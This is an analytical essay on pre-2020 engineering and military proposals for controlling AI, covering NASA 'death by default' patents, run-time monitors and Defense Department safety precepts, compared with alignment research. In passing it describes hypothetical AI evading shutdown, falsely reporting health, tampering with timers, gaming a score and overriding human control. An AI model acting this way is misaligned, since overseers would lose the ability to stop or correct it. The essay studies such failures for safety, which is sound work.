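# Proposals for controlling AI from engineering and defense before 2020, and their limited contact with alignment research

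## The two research traditions and what each meant by control

Controlling an AI system means keeping its behavior within limits that people have set, and keeping the power to correct it or switch it off. Two groups worked on this before 2020. Engineers in defense, aerospace and industrial automation started with missiles, aircraft and factory machines, and produced patents, military directives, technical standards, proofs and test reports. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who oversee them. They started later and were far fewer. The usual view is that the two groups had little to do with each other, which can be checked by looking at their citations, careers and meetings.

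Suppose a worker presses the stop button on a warehouse robot that delivers boxes, because a colleague has stepped into its path. An engineer asks whether the button cuts power to the motors, how far the robot rolls afterwards, and what happens if a wire has come loose. An alignment researcher asks whether the robot's objective gives it a reason to avoid being stopped. If its training rewarded delivered boxes, a stopped robot receives no reward, and a robot able to plan around people could get more by keeping them away from the button. Either problem can occur without the other. The robot might keep people from reaching a button that works, or it might have no tendency to resist but fail to stop because a relay has welded shut.

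### The engineering side

Aircraft designers long worked by trial and error. They built the best aircraft they could, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew it again. *The History of System Safety* explains that this approach, known in the industry as "fly-fix-fly", was inadequate for nuclear weapons and spacecraft because they had to be safe the first time.

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson recounts in *An Introduction to System Safety* that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. The US Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but the Atlas had no pilot. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management. Each engineer had been responsible for the reliability of one component, and many problems arose at the interfaces between components.

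The engineering discipline of system safety grew out of those losses. Its engineers find hazards in a whole system, including the people in it, and design them out or limit them. The Minuteman missile was the first weapon with a formal system safety program in its contract. NASA copied much of the military practice after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. A robot moving fast down an aisle where people walk is a hazard even if it hits nobody. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E, ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. The first choice is a design without it, followed by design changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, added protective devices, warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. A stop button is an added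 device, so it ranks about third, and a system safety engineer would first ask why people and robots share the aisle.

This discipline also studied accidents in which no part had failed. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The sensors in the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines both worked as specified, but the way they interacted caused the loss. Alignment researchers would recognize the problem of software that meets its specification with disastrous results, so the split between "circuit" and "objective" was a simplification from the start.

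Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC 2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover by 5 millimeters must cut the motor's power and apply a brake, so that the blade stops within one second. This is a stop function, meaning any built-in means by which a person or device halts a machine. The engineer must then decide how unlikely a failure has to be, using a scale of four "safety integrity levels", and the blade gets level 2. The commission also acknowledges that most such systems are too complex for anyone to test every possible behavior.

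Stopping can be dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft in flight. Engineers therefore use the term "safe state" for a condition, such as powered down or weapon unarmed, that prevents harm while the system is in it. The robot's safe state is normally standing still, unless it is blocking a fire exit. Military engineers made the definition depend on circumstances. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) counts an armed weapon as being in a safe state while it engages a target, "except to the enemy", but not during transport. The revised edition, the department's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), more strictly defines a safe state as one in which the system "can perform no harm to humans, or other entities", a definition that an armed weapon seems unable to meet.

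Weapon safety was a separate specialty within this tradition. Its typical device keeps a weapon inert by preventing the fuze from arming until several conditions hold. The 2007 guide added safety precepts for unmanned vehicles, which are short rules for designing, managing or operating them safely. Engineers and program managers from the four armed services, NASA, industry and universities drafted the precepts. The Pentagon's binding policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, followed in 2012.

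The 2007 guide also describes a "safety kernel", an independent program that watches for unsafe states and returns the system to a safe one. This is a kind of run-time monitor, a separate, simpler component that checks a system's actions as they happen and can block or replace them. On the warehouse robot, the monitor might be a small program that applies the brakes near people whatever the route planner commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a May 2016 case in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor that the Air Force had begun fitting in 2014 leveled the wings and pulled the jet up.

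Such a monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks any rule. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car that is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. The approach is attractive for learned software because the monitor does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without proving the safety argument again.

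Space and defense agencies also paid for research on software agents, programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal. One motive was that a probe far from Earth cannot wait for instructions on every fault. In 1999 NASA let an experimental agent run its Deep Space 1 probe for short periods. NASA also holds patents on agents with "death by default", a design in which a machine shuts itself down unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

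### The alignment side

Alignment research plausibly began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces the field's ideas to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and dates its formal shape to the mid-2010s. In this account, safety engineering is a distant ancestor of both AI safety and AI ethics, and AI safety researchers took up safety engineering later, after critics complained that their field was too narrow.

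It is hard to establish how small the alignment field was in its early years, because headcounts are scarce and publication counts are a poor substitute. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked rise from 2015. Their total is too high for alignment because they included privacy, fairness and explainability, and work on interpreting models drove most of the growth. Interruptibility, the topic nearest to the stop button, drew little attention. The count also covers core alignment work too thinly, since much of that work appeared in blog posts and their comments, and MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research.

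*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reports that AI safety still had no conference of its own in early 2021, though workshops on it had become regular events at the large machine-learning meetings. *Why They're Worried* (2023) repeats a TIME magazine estimate that 80 to 120 people worldwide were working full-time on alignment. The field had been growing for years by then, so if the estimate is even roughly right, the community before 2015 must have been tiny.

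Support for AI safety grew faster than work on it. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted AI safety to have higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey. The surveys may have defined AI safety differently, and the later definition ("more robust, more trustworthy") was broad enough that most control engineers could have said they were already working on it.

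*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes a 2024 ethnography of the community by Ahmed and colleagues, who watched its members on forums, on forecasting platforms and in prize competitions. They found close networks and a shared jargon.

Two of those terms, corrigibility and specification gaming, matter most for the stop button. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without working against it. A corrigible warehouse robot halts when someone presses the button, and it does nothing beforehand to make pressing it harder. Juric and colleagues describe corrigibility as reasoning that reflects an agent's own incompleteness and possible dangerous flaws. Under this description, the robot must do more than obey; its planning must also allow for its objective being wrong. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective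 while defeating its purpose. A robot rewarded for emptying shelves may tip the boxes onto the floor. Alignment researchers have since formalized the incentive to avoid shutdown, and they dispute how often it would arise in practice.

### Who or what is the adversary?

Every safety method rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what can go wrong and whether anyone or anything will try to defeat the method. A lock on a robot's control cabinet, for example, assumes a curious passer-by and would not stop a determined burglar. Functional safety assumed faults such as worn parts, bad specifications, software errors, human mistakes and electrical interference. The IEC guide expressly excludes precautions against unauthorized people who damage a safety system. Alignment researchers add the possibility that the machine may plan its way around the safeguard, which barely appears on the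 engineers' lists.

The line was not absolute, though. *S3A* (2012) uses Simplex, a run-time monitor design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex, unverified one. Engineers had mainly used Simplex to cope with software too complicated to verify. *S3A* applies it to malware that has already infected the complex controller, and builds on a version in which the safety controller and the switching logic run on a separate chip. The hostile intent still comes from outside, because a human attacker wrote the malware, but this makes little difference to the monitor's task. The monitor must still work when something capable and uncooperative is issuing the commands, which is close to what an alignment researcher would want from it.

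### What counts as outside work, and why the line falls at 2020

Outside work means patents, military directives and guides, technical standards, and engineering papers on autonomous or learning machines, written before 2020 by people who neither belonged to alignment organizations nor published through that community's channels. Affiliation and publication channel matter as well as topic, so a NASA patent on stop buttons counts as outside work but a MIRI paper on them does not. Some people had ties to both groups, and they are the interesting cases for any measure of contact.

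The two traditions are harder to separate from 2020 on. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", covers the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The department's 2021 weapon-safety guide listed "perverse instantiation" among its concerns. Bostrom had used that phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a machine that fulfills a goal in a way its makers never wanted. Because the guide uses Bostrom's vocabulary, it is no longer clear evidence of two separate traditions.

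Alignment research was changing as well. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling together rose from 18% to 60%. Some of the yearly shares are based on fewer than fifty papers, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but a fall that steep is unlikely to be noise. A comparison extended to the present would therefore include years in which alignment research had become a different field.

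Later publications can still be evidence about earlier work. For example, Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that was already flying in 2014. The term "AI control" can be confusing because since 2023 it has also referred to a separate research program on safely getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their safeguards.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The record on the outside proposals is a mixture, and much of it cannot show that anything worked.

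- A patent shows that someone wrote an idea down by a certain date and that an examiner thought it new. Nobody has to build the thing.
- A directive shows what a department required of its own people. It does not show that they complied, or that complying helped.
- A guide is weaker than a directive. The Department of Defense meant its 2007 precepts to influence designs but "not dictate specific solutions", and the 2021 edition leaves Directive 3000.09 in force unchanged.
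- A standard shows what a manufacturer must do in order to claim conformity. Whether conforming machines hurt fewer people is a separate question, which takes injury data to answer.
- A mathematical proof gives certainty about a model. Real machines depart from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues state plainly that a large enough departure voids the guarantee. A proof that the robot stops within a meter on dry concrete does not cover an oily floor.
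- Simulations and flight tests cover the situations that someone thought to try. The F-16 rescue is good evidence for the monitor, but the controller it overrode was an unconscious human and not a learning system.
- Accident records show real failures, though only those that somebody investigated and published.
- Citations and shared authorship show contact on paper. They miss conversations, and a citation does not prove that anyone read the work.

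Combining these methods helps to a limited extent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats system design, testing and formal verification as complementary, and concludes that none of them alone can guarantee that a learning machine will behave only in ways its builders foresaw. It proposes a run-time monitor based on the Simplex pattern, which *S3A* had used against malware fourteen years earlier.

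## What patents proposed: stay-alive signals and built-in ethical rules

NASA's patents on death by default grew out of a plan to send about 1,000 spacecraft, called the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm, into the asteroid belt. Each would weigh a kilogram or less and travel by solar sail. In *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* (2004), Sterritt and Hinchey expected the swarm to lose 60 to 70% of its craft when it first entered the belt. Replies from mission control would take more than 40 minutes, so the surviving craft would have to deal with faulty members themselves.

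Roy Sterritt, a computer scientist at the University of Ulster, and Michael Hinchey, of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, borrowed the name and mechanism of apoptosis, or "death by default", from biology for use in spacecraft and software agents. A cell carries a program for destroying itself and survives only while it keeps receiving chemical "stay alive" signals.

### How a craft keeps its permission to run

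NASA filed a provisional application in December 2004 and the full one on 29 September 2005. Hinchey and Sterritt (2006), in *System and method for managing autonomous entities through apoptosis*, divide the swarm into workers, which carry instruments, messengers, which relay communications, and rulers, which assign tasks and control the workers' permission to run. Supervision is a loop:

1. The worker sends a heartbeat signal, which means only "I am alive".
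2. It also sends a pulse signal, which adds a summary of its health: sensor trends, warnings and how urgent they are.
3. The ruler compares both with stored rules about expected behavior, and may use statistics or a neural network to project whether the worker is heading for failure.
4. If there is no alarm, or the worker can recover from the problem, the ruler sends a stay-alive signal.
5. Otherwise the ruler withdraws the signal, the worker drops out, and the ruler can give its task to another craft.

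The claims in this application, the numbered sentences that define what the inventors want to own, list four events that can count against a worker: incorrect operation, "emergent behavior", failure to repair itself, and a likelihood of jeopardizing the main objectives. The inventors use "emergent behavior" to mean complex patterns that arise when many agents interact and that nobody could easily predict from any single agent. A swarm can show such behavior even if no craft in it has acquired a goal of its own.

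In the inventors' example, the ruler withdraws a worker's signal if emergent behavior comes with an effect on the mission, and can let the worker continue if it doesn't. This is sensible because members of a swarm are supposed to do things together that none does alone, but the scheme then depends on telling harmful patterns from useful ones. Hinchey and Sterritt suggest watching for signs such as unusual demands on resources, and leave the detector to whoever builds the system.

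The design has a larger weakness as a control on a learning machine, because the pulse signal carries the worker's own report of its health. A failing battery would show up in the signal, but a craft whose software had learned to report good health would keep its permission. Some of the claims cover an "evolvable neural interface" that generates the stay-alive signal, so the ruler may be a learning system too, and the design would then lose the simplicity of a run-time monitor.

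The inventors' threat model helps explain these choices. They treated a NASA mission as "a trusted private environment", where the remaining worry was an agent working in the wrong context or drifting outside acceptable limits. They also had good reason to want a last resort. A NASA project had tried to verify the swarm's design mathematically, but Sterritt and Hinchey's *Biologically-Inspired Concepts for Autonomic Self-Protection in Multiagent Systems* reports that most of the probabilities it needed would be "little more than guesswork". Nobody had experience with such systems, and the systems would change as they learned. Their *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions* proposes self-destruction for the cases that verification misses and self-repair cannot fix.

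### Checking unknown agents

The application also covers agents that arrive from outside, such as programs that move between computer networks. The host sends the visiting agent an "Alice" signal, short for "autonomic license". The agent must reply in the right format, before a deadline, and with a valid reason for being there. Depending on the reply, the host can admit the agent, restrict it, block it, withdraw its stay-alive signal or order it to self-destruct.

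The last two options work only if the visitor's makers built in a self-destruct routine, which someone writing a hostile program is very unlikely to do. Blocking doesn't depend on such a routine and is ordinary computer security.

Credentials also fail to catch a software agent that is genuine but out of date. Sterritt and Hinchey retell a story from the security researchers Greenberg and colleagues about a server named omega.univ.edu. A few years after retiring it, its operators gave the name to a new computer. Email that had been held on internet relays began to arrive, much of it three years old. An agent stranded in the same way could arrive with valid credentials and install an obsolete upgrade that brings down the network. A permission that had expired in the meantime would stop it. This is probably the best argument for death by default outside spaceflight, and it applies even when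 no machine misbehaves.

### Why silence should mean stop

The idea behind stay-alive signals is older than computing. A train's dead man's handle applies the brakes when the driver lets go, even if the driver can no longer give a command. In *Apoptotic Robotics* (2011), Sterritt argued for building robots this way. He called an explicit self-destruct signal "weak" apoptotic computing and death by default "strong", and complained that most researchers who used the biological term had built only the weak kind.

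He gave two reasons for preferring the strong kind. If an agent carrying password updates ends up in hostile hands, a self-destruct order will never reach it. And a robot that adapts may learn to ignore such an order. Alignment researchers later studied a similar problem in work on safe interruptibility and the off-switch game.

Sterritt also argued that the final control must lie outside the machine's "self". Self-monitoring could fail because the sensors miss something, or because the machine has learned a kind of denial about its own condition. The most extreme possibility he listed was an "intelligence explosion" that produces selfish behavior. He was not especially alarmist about this, and noted that the press had sensationalized a 2009 expert panel on the future of AI that had dismissed much of the hype about a technological singularity. Even so, this passage comes closer to the concerns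 of alignment research than anything in the 2005 application.

Sterritt's claim that only a built-in default death can guarantee safety is too strong. A robot that could learn to ignore an order might also learn to reset its own timer, replay an old permission or send a pulse falsely reporting that all is well. Default death helps against such a robot only if it can't tamper with the timer or the permission check, for instance because they are on a separate chip like the one in the *S3A* work. Default death does, however, remove the need for a shutdown command to get through in an emergency.

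The 2005 application is also looser than Sterritt's later definition, because it treats sending a stay-alive signal and merely "not withdrawing" one as equivalent. It therefore covers machines that die by default, stopping unless they receive the signal, as well as a weaker design in which a machine keeps running until someone withdraws its permission.

Sterritt also worried about jamming. An attacker who blocks radio traffic can keep a self-destruct order from reaching a dangerous machine. Under death by default, the attacker can also destroy healthy machines by blocking the signals that permit them to keep running. He considered networks that resist jamming a critical part of any future self-managing system.

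### The price of false shutdowns

A healthy craft can lose its signal without an attack. Hinchey and Sterritt do not specify the interval between signals or how many misses trigger a shutdown. As an example, suppose a ruler sends a signal every 10 seconds, each signal has a 1% chance of getting lost, and a craft shuts down after three losses in a row.

If the losses are independent, the chance that any three given signals all fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If each signal is lost with probability *p*, the average number of signals until the first run of three losses is (1 + *p* + *p*²) / *p*³. With *p* = 0.01, this is 1,010,100 signals, or about 117 days.

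That may be tolerable for one craft. A swarm of 1,000 would lose 8 or 9 healthy craft a day, and without replacements only about 44 would be left after a year. One remedy is to allow more misses. In the table, replacements keep the swarm at 1,000.

| Misses in a row before shutdown | Average time to a false shutdown, one craft | False shutdowns, swarm of 1,000 | Longest a craft runs after permission ends |
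|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 hours | about 855 a day | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 117 days | 8 to 9 a day | 30 seconds |
| 4 | 32 years | one every 12 days | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 3,200 years | one every 3 years | 50 seconds |

Requiring one more missed signal before shutdown makes false shutdowns about 100 times rarer and lets a faulty craft run only ten seconds longer. On these numbers, the designer should require five missed signals.

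These figures hold only if losses are independent, and radio losses tend to come in bursts. Suppose 1% of signals are lost overall, but after one loss the next signal has a 50% chance of failing too. With a limit of three misses, the average time to a false shutdown falls from 117 days to a little over two hours. Raising the limit by one miss only doubles that time. To get back to 117 days, the designer would have to raise the limit to 14, which would let a faulty craft run for up to 140 seconds.

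A shared outage is worse because it shuts down the whole swarm at once. If a solar storm blocks all radio for a minute, this happens under every limit in the table. Surviving a one-hour blackout would take a limit of more than 360 misses, but a craft that had lost its permission for good reason could then also keep operating for an hour.

The swarm's structure can also cause shared outages, because the rulers reach their workers through messengers. The plan called for sub-swarms of about 100 craft, so one failed messenger could cut off a large group. The inventors proposed promoting a worker to replace a damaged ruler or messenger. With a limit of three missed signals, the promotion would have to finish within half a minute.

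### The later NASA patents

A false shutdown matters less if the craft can wake up again. *Systems, methods and apparatus for quiesence of autonomic systems with self action* (Hinchey and Sterritt, 2011) therefore adds a sleep state. A suspect craft goes to sleep first and self-destructs only if no reprieve arrives within a set time. In the example above, sleep would turn most of the daily losses into interruptions, provided the waiting time was longer than the usual outage.

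Other patents from the same circle describe spacecraft that can sacrifice themselves for the rest of the swarm, including Hinchey and Vassev (2012), *Method of improving system performance and survivability through changing function*. Sterritt and Hinchey (2015), *Autonomic and apoptotic, aeronautical and aerospace systems, and controlling scientific data*, includes sample code for this. When a worker craft's instrument fails, the code checks whether the craft can become a ruler, a messenger or a shield for other craft, with self-destruction as the fallback. Before turning a craft into a shield, the code switches off the craft's functions for healing, protecting, adapting and optimizing itself.

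A craft that still protected itself would make a poor shield. The programmers could remove this conflict because they had written self-protection as a separate module with an off switch, whereas a trained neural network has no labeled switch of that kind.

The 2015 patent also lets the system generate replacements for agents that have self-destructed. It gives each agent a "self-esteem" score based on performance and trust, and agents with higher scores may copy themselves faster. If the score is imperfect, agents that game it would also multiply faster, so a system meant to remove bad agents would also spread specification gaming.

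The link between the 2005 application and granted patents has to be put together from several records. The University of Ulster has two records titled *Swarm autonomic agents with self-destruct capability* (2004; 2005), dated 1 December 2009 and 12 April 2011, which are probably the dates of two grants. The first matches US patent 7,627,538, which Hinchey and Sterritt (2010) list under that title. The second fits US patent 7,925,600, issued to Hinchey and others in April 2011. The sleep patent, number 7,899,760, explicitly cites the 2005 application as its origin.

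A US patent normally lasts 20 years from the first full application, so the basic term of all three ended on 29 September 2025. The patent office extends terms to make up for its own delays, and it added 260 days to the sleep patent, which can therefore last until June 2026 at the latest. The first direct grant took over four years to issue, so it may have a long extension, but any remaining protection will end soon. The 2015 patent relies on a later filing and could last until May 2028 if NASA keeps paying the fees.

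### LaMuth's coded virtues

Hinchey and Sterritt had no theory of good behavior beyond serving the mission. The inventor John LaMuth tried to supply one in *Inductive inference affective language analyzer simulating artificial intelligence* (LaMuth, 2003), a patent for a conversational computer built on a ten-level hierarchy of virtues and vices, from guilt and worry at the bottom to mystical values such as bliss and harmony at the top.

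The hierarchy yields 320 definitions, each with its own group of processors. When someone speaks to the machine, every group compares the sentence's grammar, such as verb tense and the person of the pronouns, with its template. The best match identifies the speaker's motive. A control unit then predicts the most likely next motive, such as prudence, and looks up sentences in which people have expressed it. It replaces their details with those of the current conversation, checks that each result still matches prudence and doesn't match any other definition too closely, and outputs the best candidate.

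LaMuth realized that a machine able to recognize vices could also voice them. He therefore added "Ten Ethical Laws of Robotics" as a more systematic successor to the laws of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Under the fourth law, for example, the machine promises to uphold prudence, justice, temperance and fortitude rather than insurgency, vengeance, gluttony and cowardice. Two further rules forbid extremes. LaMuth expected these rules to produce "a truly flawless simulation of virtue".

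The patent itself shows why the scheme can't work as a safety measure. The machine scores how well a sentence fits the template for prudence, regardless of what happens if someone takes the advice. A calm, well-formed recommendation to mix two dangerous cleaning products could pass. The laws also have no order of priority. Asimov's robots must obey people unless obeying would harm someone, but LaMuth's numbers only mark levels in his hierarchy, so the machine has no rule for when justice and charity conflict. Using a word such as "cruelty" in a law also leaves most of the problem unsolved, because someone or something must still recognize cruelty in a new situation.

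LaMuth's patent describes the ten laws but does not claim them. Its two claims both cover decoding and simulating emotional language. The patent's basic term ended in August 2020.

### How far a patent counts as evidence

Hinchey and Sterritt described their design in NASA patent filings about a decade before alignment research became a formal field. They were not the first to propose programmed death for software, as Sterritt's own survey of earlier work shows. Their patents protect a particular combination of signals, roles and responses.

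A patent has to give enough detail for others to try the design, but it is weak evidence that anyone in AI safety read it. Whether alignment papers cite these patents is a separate question. Patent examiners search for earlier work to check that an invention is new, and they do not review its safety. Because the Ulster invention is a self-destructing robot named after a biological process, the earlier documents listed in its record include ones on an electronic pet, a detector for tampering with vehicle speed sensors and a protein associated with cell death.

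There is limited evidence that the method was used. In 2004 Sterritt and Hinchey wrote that the general version of their proposal could only be "put out there" as a concept, because agent systems had no agreed standards. According to a 2018 notice in Tech Briefs, NASA was still looking for partners to develop the method further. Mobility Engineering's *Autonomic and Apoptotic Highly Distributed System* (2020) then reported that Goddard had developed software of this kind for satellite swarms and extended it to cloud computing. This notice is not evidence that the software ever shut down a misbehaving spacecraft or left the healthy ones running.

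## What military directives and weapon-safety guides required

The US Department of Defense, unlike a patent holder, can give orders to the people who design and operate the machines it buys. Its texts on autonomous systems range from advice, which a program manager can set aside by writing down a reason, to policy that only the deputy secretary of defense can waive. Most of what it wrote about machines that learn is advice.

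### The 2007 guide

The department's safety precepts for unmanned systems began in fiscal year 2005, when the Pentagon's coordinator for ground robots asked the Navy for common safety guidance, according to Demmick's 2008 briefing, *Safety of Unmanned Systems*. A Pentagon safety task force then widened the work to include aircraft and vessels. It stressed that it wanted "guidance vice direction", meaning advice instead of orders. About 80 specialists, including engineers from Boeing and iRobot, worked on the text in six groups.

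Engineers looked at how the armed services planned to use unmanned vehicles and asked what could go wrong at each stage, from transport to disposal. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide sorts the answers into nine "top-level mishaps", meaning outcomes that many different hazards can lead to. In these mishaps, a vehicle moves in a way nobody intended, collides with something or is lost by its operators; a weapon fires by accident, engages the wrong target or damages the vehicle carrying it; or the system injures people, damages equipment or harms the environment. The engineers listed enemy jamming and takeover among the causes, but not a machine that pursues the wrong goal.

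Six programmatic precepts cover how managers should run a safety program, five operational precepts cover how crews should use the system, and 19 design precepts cover what engineers should build. For example, crews should treat a vehicle as unsafe until they have verified that it is in a safe state. Engineers should design weapons to fire only after receiving two separate messages in the right order, and the messages should not both come from the vehicle carrying the weapon.

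Under another design precept in the 2007 guide, a vehicle that loses its command link should enter a state chosen beforehand. NASA's swarm craft, by contrast, were supposed to shut down permanently when their permission signal stopped arriving. Demmick gives the example of a drone that receives an order to fire, loses its link, turns for home as programmed, and then regains contact, at which point it might carry out the old order. He says the drone should default to an expected state, and that designers must consider limiting how long an undelivered command stays valid.

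How well a preset safe state works depends on how well it was planned. In an example from the Department of Defense's 2021 guide, the steering cable of an unmanned boat snaps. The boat detects the failure, enters its safe state and spins until it runs out of fuel.

A separate study compared the 30 precepts from 2007 with more than 115 policies, standards and guides. Twelve of the precepts appeared in no policy of the department or of any armed service. These included the abort function, the two-message rule for firing, and the rule that a vehicle obey only valid commands from an authorized source. Nine more were only partly covered, in the policies of individual services.

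This gap had little to do with autonomy. The 2007 guide uses an asterisk to mark precepts that also apply to crewed systems, and eight of the twelve missing precepts have one. Engineers had surely fitted abort switches before 2007, so the finding applies only to written policy.

Many of the precepts use "shall", which normally marks a requirement in military documents. But according to a note under each table, the text "serves only as a guide", and "shall" shows how concerned the safety community was. Even so, in July 2007 the under secretary in charge of acquisition endorsed the guide for all unmanned systems and made the precepts an item of special interest in reviews of major programs. Demmick expected a formal military handbook in 2008, and policy changes to cover the missing precepts. The reference list of the 2021 edition includes the 2007 guide but no such handbook, so that plan probably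 lapsed.

### Learning machines in the 2018 and 2021 texts

Demmick and Fornoff (2018), in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, presented a revision at a ground robotics conference. They named six gaps in which the department had no meaningful safety guidance or policy:

1. conflicting or missing definitions
2. control by authorized people and systems
3. "flexible autonomy", which people can switch on or off without reprogramming
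4. autonomy that fails safely
5. ways to verify autonomous functions
6. artificial intelligence, which in their view was advancing faster than expected and "with less safety assurance"

The department issued the finished guide in August 2021. It contained 36 precepts, compared with 37 in the presentation, and four of them directly concern machines that learn or plan.

| Subject | 2018 presentation | 2021 guide |
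|---|---|---|
| Subversion of human command | Programs ensure that the design does not allow it | Programs "should ensure" that neither design nor operation allows it, where the human is authorized |
| Learning during a mission | The operator "shall enable or disable" it to avoid hazards | The operator "should be able to disable" it |
| Partitioning of software | Non-deterministic and safety-critical software "shall be" kept separate | Safety-significant software "should be appropriately" kept separate |
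| Newly learned behavior | Should not affect safety functions before validation | The same rule, almost word for word |

The added conditions matter more than the change from "shall" to "should", because both texts were advice. Under the 2018 text, the operator "must have the ability" to abort a mission. Under the 2021 text, the operator should have that ability only "if appropriate and feasible", presumably because an underwater drone out of radio contact cannot receive an abort command.

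The precept on subversion comes closest to alignment research. The Department of Defense writes in the 2021 guide that a machine should never override human control or a person's request to regain it. In its example, a vehicle that is learning to get around obstructions deactivates human control and has a collision that the operator could have prevented. The guide gives a general cause, that the machine's goals and metrics may diverge from the human ones, but does not explain how a vehicle would come to do this. The department considers it "completely unknown" whether designers can achieve full autonomy while preventing such divergence, so each program must make sure that a human keeps command if it happens. Despite the passage's similarity to alignment research, the guide's reference list contains none.

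The guide's remedy is to keep the abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command pathway, as a "back door" around any AI function that would otherwise prevent a shutdown. Like the timer in NASA's stay-alive scheme, the back door helps only if the AI software cannot tamper with it.

In the 2021 text, a machine in "learning mode" can change the logic by which it makes decisions. If it does so after testers have validated that logic, the validation no longer holds. With learning mode off, the machine may still collect data and even develop and store new logic, but it must not act on that logic. Engineers can examine the stored logic after the mission and consider whether to give it to every machine of the same type. If one machine keeps learning in the field, its behavior may become unique, and tests of other machines of its type will not cover it.

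However, the department allowed a system to keep learning during a mission if the benefit justified the risk of using unvalidated logic. This is consistent with the precept on newly learned behavior only if the learning does not affect safety functions, which is hard to guarantee for a vehicle that is learning to steer.

In 2007 the engineers wanted safety-critical software to have only "required and intended functionality". Nobody can show that a trained neural network meets this rule, and the later precepts omit it and rely on partitioning instead. In one of the 2021 examples, non-deterministic navigation software, which may respond differently when the same situation recurs, chooses a ground vehicle's path. Separate software on a different processor checks that the vehicle will not tip over.

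The guide coins the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which a person or a simple, testable program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do. A program that does this is a run-time monitor. It can limit how long and where the autonomous software acts, and how it moves the vehicle.

The 2021 guide's positions on weapons are hard to reconcile. Its notes on one precept rule out AI control of firing and release systems, but another precept allows autonomous functions to select and engage targets that an authorized human has defined in advance.

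### How much checking a piece of software needs

The precepts rely on MIL-STD-882E, the department's system safety standard, to set the amount of checking. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Software does not wear out, so its failures have no comparable rate. The standard therefore replaces probability with a "software control category", based on how much control the software has and whether anything else can intervene. Engineers combine this category with severity to get an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

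| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: gives commands that something else must complete, with redundant protection against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
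| 4. Influential: supplies safety information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no safety work.

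Take the ground vehicle again, this time driving among soldiers on foot:

1. It could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic.
2. The learned navigation software steers and brakes, and nothing else can intervene in time. That puts it in category 1.
3. The table gives index 1.
4. The team must do all four analyses and the in-depth tests. If it leaves any of this undone, the standard treats the software as a high risk, which a senior official must accept before anyone is exposed to it.

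Suppose the engineers add a separate monitor that can brake in time. The navigation software moves to category 2, but its index stays at 1 because the worst outcome is still a death. If the worst outcome were only "critical", such as injuries that hospitalize several people, the monitor would change the index from 1 to the less demanding 2. So a run-time monitor can make a vehicle much safer, but the engineers must still analyze the learned software, at least where someone could die.

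That analysis is difficult for neural networks because their behavior depends on many learned numbers, which reviewers cannot read line by line as they can code. According to the Department of Defense's 2021 guide, using AI does not reduce the rigor required. The department also warned in the guide that current techniques would probably become insufficient for autonomous functions, in which case it might be unable to certify the software.

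### What Directive 3000.09 required in 2012

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), binds the whole department, including the armed services. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that a person has selected. Designers must build both kinds to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", ban autonomous weapons, or require a person to approve each shot.

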